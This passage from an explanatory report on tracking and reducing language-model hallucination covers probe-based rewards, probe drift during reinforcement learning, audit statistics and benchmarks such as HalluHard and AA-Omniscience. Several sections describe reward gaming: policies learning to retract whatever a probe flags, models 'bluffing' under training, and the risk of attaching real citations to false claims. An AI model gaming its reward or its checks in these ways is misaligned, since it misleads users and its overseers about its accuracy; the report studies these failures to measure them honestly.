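On held-out claims whose boundaries Gemini had marked, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In use, the probes have to locate the claims themselves, in text that changes as the system inserts repairs. Under those conditions, 85% of their flags were correct (precision), and they caught 56% of the false claims (recall, or detection rate).

Out of 100 false claims that remain after the earlier stages, the probes therefore miss 44. Of the 56 they catch, the model corrects about 12, properly retracts about 20 and mishandles about 24.

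False alarms also do more damage after training. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept it in 29% to 44% of cases, while the trained model almost never did. This is probably because the reward gives no credit for keeping a claim, so the policy learns to withdraw or change whatever the probes flag. The overall effect is small, at about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the 58% figure already counts these as new errors. But about 3% of answers had serious problems of this kind. In one answer about a real US Supreme Court case, the model said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said.

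A greater source of doubt is that the same Gemini model, with largely the same prompts and search tools, produced the labels for the probes and later counted the false claims. If Gemini tends to reject true claims that are hard to look up, the probes would learn to flag them, the policy would learn to withdraw them, and the evaluation would record an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own searches but give no error rate.

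### Whether probes stay accurate during training

A model trained on a probe's scores may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could cause this. They found no sign of it in their 360 training steps. The share of repairs that Gemini graded as successful rose during training along with the reward. Choosing repairs with the reward probes also resolved about 55% of the caught claims whether the probes ran on the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's.

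In their detailed results without inserted repairs, the detection probes caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. False alarms rose from about 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. The probes' error rates therefore hardly changed, at least as measured with Gemini.

Training can change a model's activations enough to make a probe inaccurate, even if the probe plays no part in the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov trained probes on their logic task before reinforcement learning and tested them again afterwards. In runs where the model had collapsed into bluffing, the old probe's accuracy was as low as 51%, close to guessing, but its AUROC was at least 0.92. The probe still tended to score one kind of problem higher than the other, but the scores had shifted so far that the old threshold no longer separated them. A newly trained probe reached at least 97% accuracy. In runs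 where the model stayed mostly honest, the old probe remained more than 90% accurate.

A drop in a probe's accuracy can therefore mean only that a fixed threshold, such as Goodfire's 0.7, needs adjusting.

Sometimes the ranking fails too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A simple conversion between the old and new activations restored the probes. Fitting it required only the activations of both versions of the model on the same text, with no new labels.

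Placing probes in earlier layers may also help. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that internal features changed more than four times as much near the output as in the early and middle layers. Goodfire's probes use layers 20 and 30 of Gemma's 48, while those of Obeso and colleagues sit about 95% of the way through the model. The later position caused no problem for detection in a fixed model, but it would probably be riskier in one that is still training.

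The most direct follow-up, also from Goodfire, is *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to discourage several kinds of unwanted behaviour. The original probe stayed largely reliable when its score was used only as a reward. It became much less accurate when training also adjusted the activations directly to lower the score, although a newly trained linear probe could usually recover the information. In experiments on harmful answers, scores from a frozen copy of the model led to less harm than scores from continually updated probes, at the same level of usefulness. This supports the frozen-copy design, but the experiments covered reward hacking, flattery and harmful content, not hallucination.

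Independent evidence on hallucination comes from Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*. They trained systems that answer questions from supplied documents. The reward combined two terms:

reward = α × overlap with the reference answer − λ × estimated risk of hallucination

where α and λ are weights. The risk came from a small classifier that used the strength of signals in selected parts of the model. It learned from pairs of true and false answers in TruthfulQA, so this reward needed no new fact-checking. The classifier stayed fixed during training, as did the underlying model, to which the researchers added small trainable components.

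With Jia and colleagues' method, the share of answers containing unsupported claims was 10.7 percentage points lower than with the strongest rival system on Qwen3 8B, 5.6 points lower on Llama 3 8B and 3.3 points lower on Llama 2 13B. Answers also matched the references slightly better on average. Jia and colleagues measured support only against the supplied documents, which is easier than checking claims against the world, and the gain varied threefold between models. Still, a separate group also reduced hallucination using another kind of internal signal and much cheaper labels.

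## Tracking progress between checkpoints and releases

A model can learn to exploit mistakes in its reward, whether the reward comes from a probe or a fact-checker, so developers need a second measurement that is not used in training. This measurement can be slower and more expensive per answer than the reward because it only has to cover a few hundred answers per checkpoint.

### A measurement separate from the reward

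The second measurement should use a different grader from the one that produces the reward, and preferably a different method, as in the tests of Binary RAR. Developers should also test every checkpoint on the same prompts and keep those prompts out of training.

One way to check whether test questions have leaked into training data is to publish only some of them. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, has both public and private questions. A model that had trained on the public questions would score higher on them than on the private ones. When this version came out in October 2026, 86 models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there was no sign of a leak.

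If the grader or the questions change, the developer has to score the old checkpoints again. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI advises against comparing new safety test scores with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. Instead, it reports new scores for some earlier models, although these may come from updated versions of those models. A developer who has saved every checkpoint can retest exactly the same model.

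For short questions, the results should give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. Long answers also need a measure of detail. OpenAI published suitable figures with GPT-5 in August 2025, in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
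| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The GPT-5 system card lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. We can use the last column to estimate how many true claims each successor lost along with the false ones. GPT-4o made about 1.0 false claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 0.6, a drop of roughly 0.4, but gpt-5-main also made roughly 0.9 fewer true claims. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer false claims per answer and only 0.5 fewer true ones. The false-claim rate alone would show that both successors improved, but not that gpt-5-main lost more true claims than gpt-5-thinking did.

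### Correcting a cheap checker with an audit

A cheap checker can label thousands of claims, but the rate it gives may be wrong. People are usually more accurate but can label only a few hundred. An audit combines the two:

estimated hallucination rate = share of claims that the checker flags + average of (human label − checker's label) on the audited claims

where a label is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one.

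Suppose the checker labels 5,000 claims, and both people and the checker label another 200. In each set, 20% of the claims are false. The checker's detection rate is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate is 0.1, so it flags about 24% of claims. Among the 200 audited claims, it misses about 8 false ones, each with a difference of +1, and flags about 16 true ones, each with a difference of −1. The average difference is (8 − 16)/200, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24% − 4% = 20%.

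If the claims are independent, each difference has a variance of 0.04 + 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.1184, and each of the checker's labels has a variance of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824. The standard error is

√(0.1184/200 + 0.1824/5,000) = 2.5 percentage points

The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 2.8 points. Adding the other 5,000 labels reduces the error about as much as 55 more human labels would. Ten times as many of these would still only lower it to 2.4 points, because nearly all of the error comes from the audit.

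Whether the cheap labels are worth buying depends on the subject. At a tenth of a cent each, 5,000 of them cost $5. At the 2023 rates that Min and colleagues paid, 55 human labels on simple biographies would cost about $5 to $8, so the developer might as well buy those instead. For research reports, at nearly $8 per claim, 55 human labels would cost more than $400.

The developer can get more out of the cheap labels by giving them less weight. With this checker, 67% of flagged claims are false, and so are 5% of unflagged ones. A flag is therefore worth about 0.6 of a false claim. Multiplying the checker's labels by 0.6 in both parts of the formula keeps the estimate correct on average and lowers its standard error:

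| Labels used | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | 2.8 points | 200 |
| With 5,000 cheap labels at full weight | 2.5 points | 255 |
| With 5,000 cheap labels at a weight of 0.6 | 2.2 points | 340 |
| With 5,000 labels from a better checker, at full weight | 1.3 points | 980 |

The better checker detects 95% of hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Improving the checker is therefore far more useful than running a mediocre one on more claims.

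Even a corrected estimate is too imprecise to detect small changes. If two checkpoints are evaluated on separate samples and each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to confirm a 10-point improvement between releases but not a 2-point improvement between checkpoints.

Developers have to repeat the audit for each checkpoint, because the checker's error rates can change. In the earlier example of false progress, the measured rate fell from 24% to 22% while the true rate stayed at 20%. Subtracting the old correction of 4 points from 22% would give 18%, while a new audit would give a correction of 2 points and the true rate of 20%.

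If auditors look only at flagged claims, they will never find the false ones that the checker missed. Taking one claim from each of 200 answers is better than taking every claim from 10 biographies, because labels within a biography are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, as in the earlier example, 200 claims from 10 biographies carry only as much information as about 30 independent ones. The correction can only be as good as the human labels. If the auditors share a misconception, such as the one about the relativity prize, the corrected estimate will include it.

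### Citations and code that a program can look up

Some false statements are easy to detect exactly. A program can check whether a cited article is in a catalogue, or whether a software package exists, without judging what the text means. The share of invented citations is therefore an attractive proxy for the hallucination rate.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a proxy can be trusted. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three subjects, a judge model checks up to five claims from each answer and counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support it.

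A model can cite a real source and still make a false claim about it, so checking only that the source exists can miss hallucinations. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

These are the failure rates on research questions:

| Model | Source check, without search | Source check, with search | Content check, without search | Content check, with search |
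|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 nearly stopped citing sources that don't exist, but the sources still failed to support 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. A developer who tracked only nonexistent sources would wrongly conclude that the two models were equally reliable and that search had removed about four fifths of the problem.

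Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details appear mostly in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. The two models also searched differently, with Claude citing more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers.

Search reduced hallucination on some subjects but not others. It cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, but the model's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 32.2% to 15.8% on programming questions and rose slightly on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%. These models date from 2025. Newer models that can open and read whole papers may make fewer content errors, but a lower rate of invented citations would not be evidence of that.

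For programming, the judge looked for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to things that don't exist. Invented function calls were more common than invented packages or imports. A developer can test many of these by running the code, although code that runs may still do the wrong thing.

Existence checks are therefore most useful as a warning. A rise in invented citations from one checkpoint to the next means something has gone wrong, but a fall may mean either that the model is more accurate or that it has learned to attach real sources to false claims. Rewarding the model for citing sources that exist would make the second outcome more likely.

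The judge for the content check also has limits. It reads full documents, including PDFs, whereas SAFE reads only search snippets. Two postgraduate students spent around 10 hours labelling just over 120 claims from 10 answers about research. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of source checks and 87.9% of content checks, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The difference on content checks is about seven claims, which is only weak evidence that the new judge is better.

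*HalluHard* also shows why a fixed set of prompts should include longer conversations. On questions that required citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, an increase that single-question tests would miss. This happened partly because the models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of incorrect references from the first answer appeared again later.

Checking a fixed number of claims per answer stops long answers from dominating the average. Fan and colleagues argue that it also reduces the advantage of short, uninformative answers, but a model can still improve its score by writing only its safest claims, so developers need to report the level of detail as well.

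### OpenAI's results for new models

In 2026, OpenAI tested new models for hallucination on cases that users had flagged. It reported this test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7), and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

Flagged cases show whether a new model still makes mistakes that bothered real users. They are less suitable for estimating how much hallucination has fallen, because they are all cases where the old model failed. Suppose the old and new models each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. The models are equally accurate, but on the 100 questions that the old model got wrong, the new one fails only 40 times, which looks like a 60% reduction. On the 100 that the new model got wrong, the old one would look 60% better. Any prompts that a developer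 picks because earlier models failed on them have this bias to some degree.

OpenAI presents GPT-6.1 Terra as a significant step up in factuality in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. The figures, as reported in Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), come from an internal set of prompts that tend to induce errors:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
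|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | about 22.3% | 4.3% |

The newer model made fewer errors at low effort than its predecessor did at maximum effort. Sampling noise can't explain an improvement this large unless the prompt set is tiny, although the choice of prompts may exaggerate it. In the table, the error rate falls from 53.6% for the old model at low effort to 4.3% for the new one at maximum, but much of that drop is due to the extra reasoning, so a fair comparison needs the same reasoning setting for both models. The error rates don't show how much of the reduction came from the newer model abstaining more or writing less.

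Updates can also make a model less accurate. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August, so whether the release counts as progress depends on the baseline.

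In OpenAI's health test, the average answer became about 12% shorter, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. Shorter answers are often more precise, but these also contained more errors. OpenAI showed the factual error rates only in a chart, without giving the numbers in the text, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the decline was. Its comparison of the two October versions is still the right one for a developer who wants to know what the update did.

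### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis runs the same questions on models from many companies. AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its main results are

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it differs from both error rates in the SimpleQA example at the start.

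Before Artificial Analysis added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The table compares them with two models from the original test, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced in November. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
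|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | about 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate than Grok 4 but got a much smaller share of its questions wrong, which is possible because it had fewer questions left on which it could abstain.

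The hallucination rate is awkward for tracking one model over time because it divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, so it can rise as the model learns more. Suppose a checkpoint gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 30, for a hallucination rate of 20/50 = 40%. The next checkpoint makes the same 20 errors but correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one abstained on. Its hallucination rate is 20/30 = 67%. The net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, rises from 30 to 50 and describes the change better.

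A model can also have a low hallucination rate despite limited knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Only three models had a net score above 0 when the test first appeared. Some of the gain since then doesn't show in the scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. A model that gets 65 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong has a net score of 45. If 30 of its right answers were to easy questions, removing those questions leaves 35 right and 20 wrong out of 70, and the score drops to 21 even though the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's old and new scores side by side and notes that the lower scores reflect the new question set.

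Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models. According to Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the total in the current version, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. In a separate test of legal work, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This standard is stricter than either rate and takes into account how serious an error is.

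### One model, five rates

Published rates for the same model can differ enormously. These are results for GPT-5 with reasoning, except that the LongFact figure is the approximate best result for the GPT-5 family, as cited by Fan and colleagues:

| Test | Search | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | no | false claims | about 1% |
| ChatGPT conversations | yes | false claims | 4.5% |
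| ChatGPT conversations | yes | answers with a major false claim | 4.8% |
| *HalluHard* | no | claims with a missing or unsupportive source (whole answers for code) | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | not stated | wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 81% |

Part of the spread comes from the questions. LongFact's questions cover well-documented subjects, while *HalluHard* deliberately includes obscure research papers. How each benchmark defines hallucination matters just as much. In *HalluHard*, a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong source for it. AA-Omniscience's 81% rate would be about 49% if it were measured as the share of all questions answered wrongly.

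The two error rates for ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers, measure different things. Each answer contains about 7.5 claims, so if errors were independent, nearly 30% of answers would contain at least one false claim. OpenAI's answer-level rate is lower because it leaves out minor errors.

Changing the settings can reverse the ranking of two models even within one benchmark. On *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 with reasoning hallucinated less than Claude Opus 4.5 when neither used search (53.8% versus 60.0%), but more when both did (38.2% versus 30.2%).
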